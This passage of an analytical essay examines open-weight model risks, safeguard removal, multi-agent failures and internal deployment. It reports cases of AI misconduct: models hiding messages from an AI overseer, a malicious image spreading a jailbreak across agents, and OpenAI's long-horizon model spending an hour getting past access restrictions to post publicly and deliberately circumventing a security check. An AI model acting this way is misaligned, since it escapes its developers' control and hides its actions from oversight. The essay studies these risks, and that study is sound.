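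| 4. Evidence of added risk | No known case of criminals succeeding with an open model. The host of a closed model can watch its users but can't easily tell attackers from defenders |
| 5. Ease of defending | Defenders can use the same models, which have already improved one popular tool for finding flaws |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in them, and AI doesn't tilt the balance sharply towards attackers |

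Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. That was reasonable in early 2024, but several entries would be different now. GLM-5.2 can turn some known browser flaws into working attacks, and Z.ai highlighted the cyber capabilities of its successor, GLM-5.3, when announcing it. The assumption in the sixth step is also less reliable, because some closed models now refuse security work that defenders need. The marginal risk from state hacking agencies is probably still small, because they have their own tools, but the risk from moderately skilled criminals has grown.

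They reached a different verdict on sexual images of real people made without their consent, judging that open models already posed a considerable marginal risk in 2024. Photo-editing software had made such images possible for years, but open image models let people with no expertise produce them, and some of these models can run on a phone. A company that hosts an image model can block such requests.

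The answer depends heavily on the baseline. A model may add a lot compared with a web search and almost nothing compared with last month's open model. If every developer uses the second comparison, the total risk can grow without any single release looking dangerous. Suppose each new open model is 5% more dangerous than the best one before it. After 15 releases, the danger has roughly doubled:

$$1.05^{15} \approx 2.1.$$

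Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, add that OpenAI judged gpt-oss by its own standards with no outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests, and those models became part of the baseline for everyone else.

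The framework also doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, and it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. It helps identify what people disagree about, but a developer still needs another way to decide whether to release a model.

### Safeguards that survive modification

Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a common label for versions that no longer refuse requests, according to CBS News. Developers usually add safeguards after a model has learned from its training data, so the model still has the dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report that at most several hundred steps of further training consistently undo such safeguards. They instead tried to prevent the model from learning the knowledge.

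The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered text and filtered out documents related to dangerous biology for the others. The filter first searched for suspicious terms and cleared more than 90% of documents, which didn't need further review. One version removed all the flagged documents. In another, a small classifier reviewed some of them and restored those it judged harmless. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

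The filtered models did badly on questions about dangerous biology but as well as before on unrelated subjects. They also withstood 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as the older safeguards withstood. But that is only about 0.05% of the text the models were originally trained on, so an attacker with the budget that OpenAI imagined could train them on much more.

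Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information included with a question. A model that has never learned about a pathogen can still explain a paper about it. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding other safeguards helped, but no combination they tested stopped every kind of attack.

OpenAI had also reduced the biology in gpt-oss's training data, cutting several datasets by about half, and Wallace and colleagues saw no clear effect on its biology scores. This is compatible with the result from O'Brien and colleagues, who tried to remove nearly all the relevant documents, because a model can still learn a fact from half of them.

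Later research seemed to support filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes studies in which undoing a filter took orders of magnitude more computing power than undoing other safeguards. In one of these studies, which tested models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering reduced unwanted abilities more in larger models than in smaller ones. This is encouraging, although the largest open models have over a thousand times as many parameters.

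*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), a paper from October, challenges the main finding. It argues that a model can be slow to relearn something for reasons unrelated to what it knows. A toy example shows how. Take a model that multiplies its input by $w$, stored as the product $w = s \times v$, and suppose that training adjusts only $v$. Each training step then changes $w$ by

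$$\Delta w = -\eta\, s^2 g,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is how fast the error rises as $w$ increases. With $s = 1$ and $v = 2$, the model multiplies by 2. With $s = 0.1$ and $v = 20$, it also multiplies by 2 and gives exactly the same answers, but each training step changes it only a hundredth as much. A test that counts steps would rate the second version as far more resistant to tampering, even though it contains the same information.

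The paper reports that a change of this general kind, which takes little compute, gave O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model about as much apparent resistance to retraining as their filtered one. If this is right, filtering may do little or nothing to make a model harder to retrain. It would still produce a model without the dangerous knowledge at release, which helps against people who use the model unmodified. Other groups have had little time to check the result.

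Another approach is to train a model so that its dangerous knowledge sits in a separate part of the network, which the developer can remove before publishing. The developer could then host the full model for trusted users and publish the reduced one. Researchers have shown this only at small scale. The approach also suits biology better than hacking, because finding a software flaw takes much the same skill as fixing one, and a model without that skill would probably be a worse programmer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists data filters and durable removal of knowledge among the problems that need work. For now, anyone publishing a dangerous model should assume that some people will get past its safeguards.

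### Who can run the largest models

The fourth premise is weakest for the largest models. A laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold only about 2% of Kimi K3's weights. Retraining the whole model takes far more memory than running it. The standard method needs about 16 bytes for each weight, to store the weight itself, the correction to it and a record of past corrections. For K3 that comes to

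$$2.8 \times 10^{12} \times 16 \text{ bytes} \approx 45 \text{ terabytes},$$

or the memory of about 156 Nvidia B300 chips, roughly twenty times the minimum for running the model. Methods that adjust only a small part of a model need much less.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides potential users into four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers with one good machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources like those of an AI developer. Only the last two groups can substantially alter a model of K3's size. But a single team or organisation can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model, which everyone else can then download.

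An ordinary user would still need somewhere to run the altered copy, which for a model this big usually means a cloud company. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies that host particular models know which ones their customers use and could help monitor them. This gives society some control over large open models that it lacks over small ones. A customer who rents bare machines and installs the model privately is much harder to notice.

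Hardware is no barrier for smaller models. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, counts two million open models on Hugging Face, many of which run on a laptop. Krikorian is the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which supports open models. Wallace and colleagues think that even small open models may reach OpenAI's High level if progress continues at a similar pace. Hardware therefore delays the spread of a dangerous capability only until developers can fit it into a smaller model.

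### How much time defenders have

Open models trail closed ones, and the gap gives defenders some warning. An Epoch AI analysis cited in *BioTIER* (2026) put the gap at about four months in May 2026. On cyber tasks, AISI put two Chinese open models four to seven months behind. A year earlier, O'Brien and colleagues had quoted estimates of six to twelve months. The gap has probably narrowed, although these estimates measure different things. The gap also varies by task and seems to be wider for the most severe cyberattacks.

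A few months gives many companies enough time to patch their software but makes little difference in biology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in a post for the company that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Developing and distributing a defence took years even under Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines. If he is right about the attackers, the fifth premise holds for pandemics whether the lag is four months or seven.

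Open models can also help defenders. When Claude's guardrails kept Hugging Face from using the model to investigate the attack on its servers, its staff used open models instead. These were weaker than the best closed models, but they were available immediately and no provider could refuse the request.

This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need models without another company's filters, but weaker evidence for publishing the most dangerous models. Anthropic could have solved the problem by approving Hugging Face for fuller access in advance. Hugging Face is also an AI company, with the staff and machines to run a large model during an emergency. A hospital under attack has neither and would depend on a security firm to run one.

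### The July 2026 dispute

Kimi K3 made these questions a political dispute. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distilling American models. On 24 July, technology companies published an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. The original version, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gives a count of 235 on 2 August, including OpenAI, which was not an original signatory. By 3 August there were more than 270, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

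The signatories accept that published weights are beyond their developer's control and that altered versions are hard to trace. They make three main arguments for publishing anyway:

- **Defence.** Attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Outsiders can also examine open models and find their flaws, whereas a closed model may fail in ways that nobody outside the company can detect.
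- **Competition.** Companies that could never afford to train a large model can build on a published one, which lowers prices and spreads the gains from AI.
- **Independence.** Customers keep control of their own data and don't become locked into a single provider.

The second and third arguments are strong. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open models. Mozilla estimates that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4% of the revenue, so much of the benefit seems to go to users.

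The argument that open weights help defenders is more doubtful. It relies on an analogy with open-source software, where more people looking at the code means more people can fix it. But a fix works only when users install it, and somebody who uses a model to attack others doesn't want a safer version and can keep the old one.

Amodei also rejects a ban. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and says that banning American companies from using Chinese ones wouldn't stop criminals, who are unlikely to be running legitimate American companies. He wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to undergo mandatory safety tests before release. He doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks tests should settle the question. He adds that the tests would work only if China took part.

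His post doesn't explain what should happen to an open model that fails. A closed model with dangerous hacking skills can pass if its provider adds good enough filters, but an open one can't rely on filters that its users can switch off. A rule that treats both equally could therefore block the release of the most capable open models while still allowing less capable ones. Anthropic would gain from that because it sells closed models. Many of the signatories would gain if the most capable open models were released, because they sell chips or rent out the machines that open models run on.

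The most important disagreement is about timing. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Anthropic wants tests before release. Waiting for proof of harm is sensible for most products because companies can recall them, but a published model will stay in circulation even if it turns out to be dangerous. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers regulation the greater danger because it could make American open models less competitive and give governments more power over access to information.

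Scott Alexander, who has long written about the risks of AI, takes a neutral position in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He doubts that open weights can last, but he would rather wait than campaign for a ban. He thinks governments dislike preparing for disasters and overreact once one happens. He expects hacking and bioterrorism to start small, so an early attack that killed a few people would lead to strict controls before a much larger one became possible. He thinks early action is worth its political downsides only if the first sign of trouble would come too late, as he expects with a takeover by a superintelligent AI. He also values the freedom that comes from owning an AI outright.

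Alexander raises the strongest objection to his own view, which is that bioterrorism is rare and AI improves quickly, so there may be no small attack between the arrival of mildly dangerous models and extremely dangerous ones. If attempts occur at random at a rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance of getting no warning during a period of $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$. With one attempt every two years and one year between the two kinds of model, the chance is $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61%. With three attempts a year, it falls to 5%. Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, which would help his case, and thinks hacking alone will get people's attention.

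Banning open-weight releases only after a first attack would stop new releases, but published weights cannot be recalled, so the model used in the attack and every other published model would stay in circulation. Waiting is safe only if none of those models can already enable a much worse attack.

### A framework for deciding what to publish

Tse and colleagues published the most detailed procedure so far in November 2026. They work at Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that specialises in AI safety, and at Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models. They adapt an earlier framework for AI risk, much of which assumed that the developer could still control its model after release. Theirs has six stages:

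1. **Identify the risks.** The developer considers how publication would change the ways people could misuse the model or have accidents with it. Labels that mark text or images as AI-made may disappear, for example, and ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident.
2. **Set thresholds.** The developer weighs four things: where people will use the model, who might cause harm with it, what it can do, and how well society could cope. A release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what the fourth can absorb. The capability that counts is the most an expert attacker could get out of the weights, so a model that is safe enough to host may be too dangerous to publish.
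3. **Analyse the model.** Before training, the developer estimates how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. Before release, it simulates tampering, gives auditors full access to the weights and compares the model with existing tools. Afterwards it can only look for indirect signs of misuse, such as altered versions on public sites.
4. **Evaluate the risk.** The developer places the model in a zone. It can publish a green model. A yellow one gets a staged or restricted release, and a red one stays unpublished.
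5. **Reduce the risk.** Most of this work has to happen before release, starting with the training data. Later on, the sites that distribute and host models can check who their customers are.
6. **Assign responsibility.** Everyone who alters, hosts or builds on the model needs safety procedures of their own, because the developer's don't travel with the weights. Tse and colleagues leave open who is to blame when someone modifies a model and causes harm.

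The framework is useful mainly because it makes developers judge a model by what malicious users could turn it into. But it gives no numerical weights for the four factors in the second stage, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones. The yellow zone mostly consists of ways to avoid or delay full publication, so for models that are dangerous but not extremely so, Tse and colleagues largely return to Shevlane's structured access.

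They also recommend lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. This saves effort on harmless models, but because the frontier keeps rising, a model that would have caused alarm a year ago may now qualify for lighter checks, even though it is just as useful to an attacker as before. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up and advise developers to review their thresholds periodically.

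Their example of a staged release is Z.ai's own two-week delay of GLM-5.3. They leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that publication makes it worse. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, hosting companies can stop offering it and websites can delete their copies, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep using it.

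## Many independent operators

Once a developer publishes a model, thousands of organisations and people can run their own copies. Each decides which safeguards to keep, which tools to connect and which tasks to allow. Some risks come from the number of these operators, even if every system does what its operator wants.

### One disaster among many operators

Suppose that $N$ operators each have a probability $p$ of causing a disaster in a given year, and that they act independently. The chance that none of them does is $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of at least one disaster is

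$$P = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

For 1,000 operators with $p = 0.1\%$, the chance that at least one causes a disaster is about 63%. A single operator that is ten times as dangerous has a 1% chance, about the same as ten of the safer operators combined.

This seemingly strong argument for keeping dangerous capabilities in few hands depends on assumptions that rarely hold. Operators who use the same model share its flaws, so their failures aren't independent. If they all failed together or not at all, the chance of any disaster would fall to 0.1%, but all 1,000 disasters would happen at once.

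Most operators also couldn't cause a disaster if they tried. If only ten of the 1,000 have the skills and equipment for it, $P$ is about 1%, the same as for the single operator. But uneven risk can also raise $P$. If 999 operators are harmless and one is certain to cause a disaster, the average is still 0.1%, but $P$ is 100%. The number of operators matters less than whether any of them is that dangerous, which is hard to check when nobody has a list of the private copies.

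Some operators also defend the rest. If defenders stop a share $d$ of would-be disasters, then

$$P = 1-\big(1-(1-d)\,p\big)^N.$$

Stopping 90% of attacks would lower the risk from 63% to about 10%, and stopping 99% would lower it to 1%, the same as with a single operator. Defenders might achieve that 99% rate against crude attacks on well-maintained software, but probably not against an engineered pandemic.

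The formula also treats every disaster as equally bad. But a single failure could do much more damage if one party has a system that nobody else can match, because nobody is well placed to defend against it.

### The most optimistic developer decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when any one member of a group can take a step that affects everybody, the group can cause harm even if all its members want what is best for everyone. In 1859, for example, a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia, thinking they would do little harm. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

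Publishing a model's weights fits this pattern. Suppose several developers have similar models, and each publishes if it estimates that the benefits outweigh the harms. Each estimate is the true net benefit plus an independent random error. If the true net benefit is $-1$ and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, each developer has about a 16% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes is about 50% with four developers and 97% with twenty. Whether such a model is published therefore depends on the most optimistic developer, even if the group's average estimate is accurate.

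A developer can partly correct for this by asking why nobody else with a comparable model has published. If others have held back, its own estimate is probably too high. In one version of their mathematical model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that an agent acting alone should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero, but that the threshold rises to 0.54 with two agents and 1 with four.

The group can also decide together. A majority vote works well, and even letting one arbitrarily chosen member decide removes the bias towards action, because that person's estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and a conference at Asilomar the next year settled on guidelines. AI developers would find it harder to agree because they compete and work under different governments.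 National laws could settle the matter within each country, but the most permissive country's law would then determine the outcome for the world.

The same problem arises when any one member can block something useful. A safety agreement that takes effect only if every developer signs can fail because the most pessimistic one refuses.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support their advice. Much progress came from people who acted against the majority view. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, emphasizes this concession. But people may remember the successes better than the failures, and few of the celebrated cases could have caused a disaster on the scale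 of a pandemic.

The model also assumes independent errors. AI developers read the same research and run similar tests, so their errors are probably correlated, which weakens the curse. Commercial pressure strengthens it, because a developer that gains from publishing is likely to overestimate the benefits.

### Harm for which nobody is responsible

If a developer publishes a dangerous model, people at least know whom to blame. *TASRA* sorts societal-scale risks by accountability, asking whose actions led to the harm, whether those actors were unified and whether they acted deliberately. This gives six types:

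| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | Automated processes cause harm, and nobody in particular is mainly responsible for them |
| 2. Bigger than expected | A technology affects far more of society than its creators planned |
| 3. Worse than expected | Creators aim for a large benefit and cause harm instead |
| 4. Wilful indifference | Creators don't care enough about the harm to change a profitable product |
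| 5. Criminal weaponisation | Criminals turn a technology to harmful ends, such as a delivery drone that carries explosives |
| 6. State weaponisation | States use the technology as a weapon |

Having many operators makes the first two types more likely. In one of the paper's stories, a chatbot that helps people with stress does well in tests, and its makers release a free version that works offline. More than half of people in their twenties eventually use it. It often suggests getting some distance from sources of stress. Whole groups of friends hear the same advice, so many of them leave their jobs or universities together.

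*TASRA* concludes that a system should behave differently depending on how many copies are running. Advising one person to have lunch in Central Park is fine, but a million people following that advice on the same day would ruin the park. A company that hosts a model can count its users and adjust the advice, but a downloaded copy running offline cannot determine how many other copies are in use.

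The main story about diffused responsibility is the "production web", in which companies adopt software that automates management, and those that automate fully outcompete the rest. Automated firms in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing increasingly trade with each other because they are the fastest partners. For years, people benefit from cheap goods. But the firms' objectives, which they learned by imitating business leaders, don't include keeping humanity alive. The firms gradually use up farmland, water and oxygen, and by the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on these firms for their basic needs and can't stop them.

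It's only a story, and its weakest step is the loss of control. Owners, courts and electricity companies would have years to intervene. In the story, the harm builds up so gradually that people struggle to organise against it. *TASRA* also points out that the oil industry is hard to shut down or regulate, because oil companies in many places interfere with regulation. These points make a long delay plausible, but they don't show that it would last until intervention was impossible.

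*TASRA* gives the real example of the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American shares lost about $1 trillion within minutes as trading algorithms from many companies reacted to each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) adds that later research found that high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. A temporary halt in trading helped to end it. The episode shows that separate systems can amplify a shock, and that it helps if somebody can stop all of them at once.

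### How systems that work separately can fail together

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways in which groups of AI agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal choose incompatible actions. In conflict, agents with different goals miss an available outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete.

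To test for miscoordination, researchers trained one GPT-3.5 model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Each rule was sensible on its own, but the two conflicted when the models shared a road, and the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Ordinary versions of the model failed in only 2 of 40.

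The conflict experiments put models in charge of shared resources or of countries. In a benchmark called GovSim, groups of agents fished from one lake, grazed animals on common land or managed pollution. With the best of 15 models, the resource survived in only 54% of runs. In a military simulation with eight countries, all five models tested escalated at least some of the time, even from a neutral starting point.

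There is evidence of collusion in the German petrol market, where many stations adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. Their profit margins rose by 28% where two stations competed, and by 9% across all markets with competition. This suggests that the algorithms had learned, without needing to be told, not to undercut each other.

The language models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as models get better at communicating, but think conflict and collusion could get worse. In a test of collusion, one model tried to hide a message in ordinary text so that another could read it without an AI overseer detecting it. GPT-2 never succeeded, GPT-3.5 succeeded 18% of the time, and GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time.

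They also describe seven conditions that make such failures more likely: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, unstable dynamics, lack of trust, abilities or goals that emerge only in a group, and security weaknesses. One of their experiments shows how small errors build up in a network. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles again and again in different styles, and after each rewrite tested how many factual questions the text could still answer correctly. The share fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. That is a loss of only about 6% per step, since

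$$0.96 \times 0.94^8 \approx 0.59.$$

An editor who checked a single rewrite might well accept it.

Using one provider wouldn't prevent all multi-agent failures, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face all belonged to OpenAI. Copies of the same model may even collude more easily, because hidden messages got through more often when the two models shared knowledge that the overseer lacked. But a provider that hosts all the agents can read both sides of their exchanges and stop them, while separate operators may each see only their own side.

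### Personal agents on their owners' machines

OpenClaw, which became popular in early 2026, is a free, open-source agent that people install on their own computers and instruct through ordinary messaging apps. The user chooses the model behind it. As with other agent programs, a provider can halt OpenClaw only if that model is hosted.

This matters most when something spreads between agents. Hammond and colleagues describe a simulation of up to a million agents in which a single malicious image made one agent ignore its safeguards and pass the image on. The number of steps needed to infect the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size. For example, if the number of infected agents doubled each round, it would take 20 rounds to go from one to a million. Other researchers produced the same kind of spread with plain text, which an agent could receive in an email.

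A real network would be less uniform than the simulated one, and some agents would resist the attack. But a personal agent is a good target, because it may have access to its owner's email, files and passwords. If most of the agents in a network use a few hosted models, the companies hosting those models can block the malicious message for everybody within hours, whereas with downloaded models every owner has to notice the problem and install a fix.

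### General intelligence from many narrow agents

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single system that can do any task people routinely do. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that AGI may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent. The paper calls this "patchwork AGI". For example, one agent could coordinate a financial report while a second finds company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyses them. A network with enough specialists might be able to do almost any task.

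They give two main reasons to expect this. A specialist is often cheaper than a frontier model, and common protocols now let agents find each other and divide up work. The change could come suddenly if somebody introduced a much better coordinator, and it could go unnoticed because tests of individual models wouldn't reveal it.

Part of this argument is already out of date. When it was written, most models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person less than three hours. By May 2026, the evaluation group METR estimated that figure at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. One model can now do much of what used to need a team of agents, so AGI seems less likely to appear first as a patchwork of agents. The argument about cost still holds, and large networks of agents could be dangerous whether or not anyone calls them AGI.

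Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents should trade with each other in a specially designed market. Its main safeguards include:

- **Insulation.** Agents work in an environment separated from the open internet and financial systems, and people check important actions before they take effect.
- **Identity.** Each agent has a cryptographic identifier linked to a legal owner.
- **Deposits.** An agent puts up money before it takes on a high-stakes task, and loses it if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence.
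- **Charges for side effects.** An agent that fills a shared database with text that is 95% redundant pays a high fee, because it makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone else.
- **Circuit breakers.** The market slows down or stops automatically if, say, the number of transactions suddenly jumps.

Three further layers of protection support the market: minimum safety standards for each agent, constant monitoring, and outside regulation such as liability rules and compulsory insurance. Some monitoring thresholds are secret so that agents can't stay just below them.

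Tomašev and colleagues think a network like this may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can watch transactions between agents more easily than they can interpret what happens inside one model. This is plausible for agents that join the market. But somebody who runs a downloaded model and hosts their own agent can stay out of the market, and may want to because safety checks take time and money. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving safe agents certificates that let them charge more, which could attract legitimate businesses but not criminals, who have no use for a certificate.

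The market also needs an operator, which keeps the register of identities and can revoke them, freeze deposits and halt trading. Tomašev and colleagues admit that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, could capture this central infrastructure and disable it or use it as a weapon. So governing many independent operators this way partly recreates the concentration of power that having many operators was supposed to avoid. The risk is probably smaller than with a single owner of all advanced AI, since a market operator doesn't need to hold anyone's model weights, but it could still cut a rival off from the economy.

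### Running a model without an off switch

A model with open weights can't be recalled, but it may still be possible to stop most people from using it. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that running a large model for many users still takes specialised chips, which are mostly in data centres. A government could, for example, order the cloud companies in its territory to take Kimi K3 offline. Private copies would remain, but large-scale public use there would mostly end. Such an order wouldn't work for models small enough to run on a laptop.

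Decentralised computing could remove even this control. Kryś and colleagues distinguish it from distributed training, in which one company links several of its own data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. That company can still stop everything. In decentralised training, many people contribute their own machines, and nobody is in charge:

1. Each machine or group of machines trains its own copy of the model on part of the data.
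2. From time to time, the machines exchange what they have learned and combine it. Newer methods need up to about 500 times less of this communication, so ordinary internet connections may be fast enough.
3. The machines exchange updates directly with each other, without a central server.
4. New machines can join without anybody's permission, and the others check their work using cryptographic proofs.
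5. If a machine drops out, the rest reorganise and carry on.

People could also run a finished model this way by dividing it among many machines. Suppose a network splits a model into 50 parts and 20 volunteers hold each part. To stop the model, a government has to remove all 20 holders of at least one part. If it can reach each machine with a probability of 80%, its chance of success is

$$1-(1-0.8^{20})^{50} \approx 44\%.$$

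Shutting down four-fifths of the network would probably still fail to disable the model. If the weights are public, new volunteers can also download a missing part and restore the model.

Several start-ups were trying to build fully decentralised training networks as of July 2025, but none existed yet. The start-ups had trained models with about 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents, and one project, INTELLECT-1, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. Kimi K3 has 280 times as many parameters. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, sending a two-byte number for each of 10 billion parameters takes about 27 minutes, while sending K3's 1,561 gigabytes takes about 35 hours. Compression and faster connections would help, but volunteers with home computers are unlikely to train a model of K3's size soon.

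Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralised AI is good overall. If no government can shut a model down, then no government or company can take it away from its users, and they think collectively owned models could help prevent a few companies from gaining too much power. People might also let a network learn from private data, such as their conversations, if the data never left their own machines. Kryś and colleagues still expect the largest companies to stay ahead, because these companies can adopt any useful technique the volunteers invent and have far more chips to use it on.

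## Internal use of systems that are not released

A developer that neither publishes a model nor sells access to it has no outside users who could misuse it, but the model can still harm people outside the company. Agents working for the developer's staff can reach other organisations' computers over the internet, and the staff may use the model to build the next one, which the public will use. In July 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

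### The argument about internal deployment

The research organisation Apollo Research set out the main argument in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), more than a year before those disclosures. It has four steps:

1. A developer's own staff use its strongest model before anyone else does.
2. They give it wide permissions, such as access to the company's code and computers, because it gets more done that way.
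3. Few people outside the company can observe it, so independent researchers understand internal systems least.
4. The staff put it to work on building its successor.

If all four hold, a flaw can do the most damage where outsiders are least likely to notice it. The fourth step also lets a flaw pass from one model to the next. An internal model can write training code, produce training examples for the next model and grade that model's answers. If the internal model has a slight tendency to cheat on badly designed tests, it may grade similar cheating as good work, and the next model may learn to cheat too. If the developer also uses the old model to write safety tests for the new one, the tests may miss the problem. The flaw could eventually reach millions of customers who never had access to the original model.

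*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that developers often configure internal models differently from the versions they sell. For example, testers may work with the filters off.

Developers accept much of this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that securing and monitoring models becomes much more important if they can fully build their own successors. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models improve. Developers can change the second step most easily, by restricting a model's permissions and accepting slower work. How much the fourth step matters depends on how much of the research AI does.

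### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

Anthropic says that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that the figure uses a 0-to-5 scale developed by the research group Epoch AI. At level 3, AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a short instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached level 5, where no person is involved.

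Anthropic rated its own work, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* notes that the index is a prototype based on internal records such as Slack messages. The share of work that Claude leads also isn't the share of progress it causes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and nothing else changed, the remaining 74% would still take as long as before, so research would speed up by a factor of at most

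$$\frac{1}{0.74} \approx 1.35.$$

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small outside team examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees over 11 weeks. The team found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. This is more than the calculation above allows for, which suggests that much of the gain comes from work that people still direct closely.

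The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other laboratories' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, which is hard to reconcile with progress that has only doubled. They may be overestimating, or progress may be limited by something other than the work AI speeds up.

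The faster a company improves its models, the further its internal models can pull ahead of anything the public has seen. At 1.9 times the old pace, a model that stays inside for six months before release is ahead by as much as

$$6 \times 1.9 \approx 11 \text{ months}$$

of progress at the earlier rate. The models behind the latest productivity figures were all unreleased.

### OpenAI's long-running model

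In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes what else the model did.

In one internal test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour getting past restrictions meant to block outside access, then posted on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite the submission, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another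 company was testing on the speedrun.

This did no obvious harm, and the contestants benefited. But if the model had posted something dangerous, OpenAI could not have recalled it, just as a developer cannot recall published weights. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and its reasoning showed that it was deliberately working around a security check.

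After pausing internal access to the model, OpenAI built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews a whole series of actions instead of each one separately. It then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on a machine, but it timed out.

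The episode is good evidence that pre-deployment tests can miss behaviour that appears only over long tasks. It is weak evidence of how common such behaviour is, because OpenAI investigated its own model, chose the examples, and did not publish the number of sessions or the failure rate. OpenAI says it has seen no serious circumvention since restoring access, but its report covers only several weeks.

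### The attack on Hugging Face

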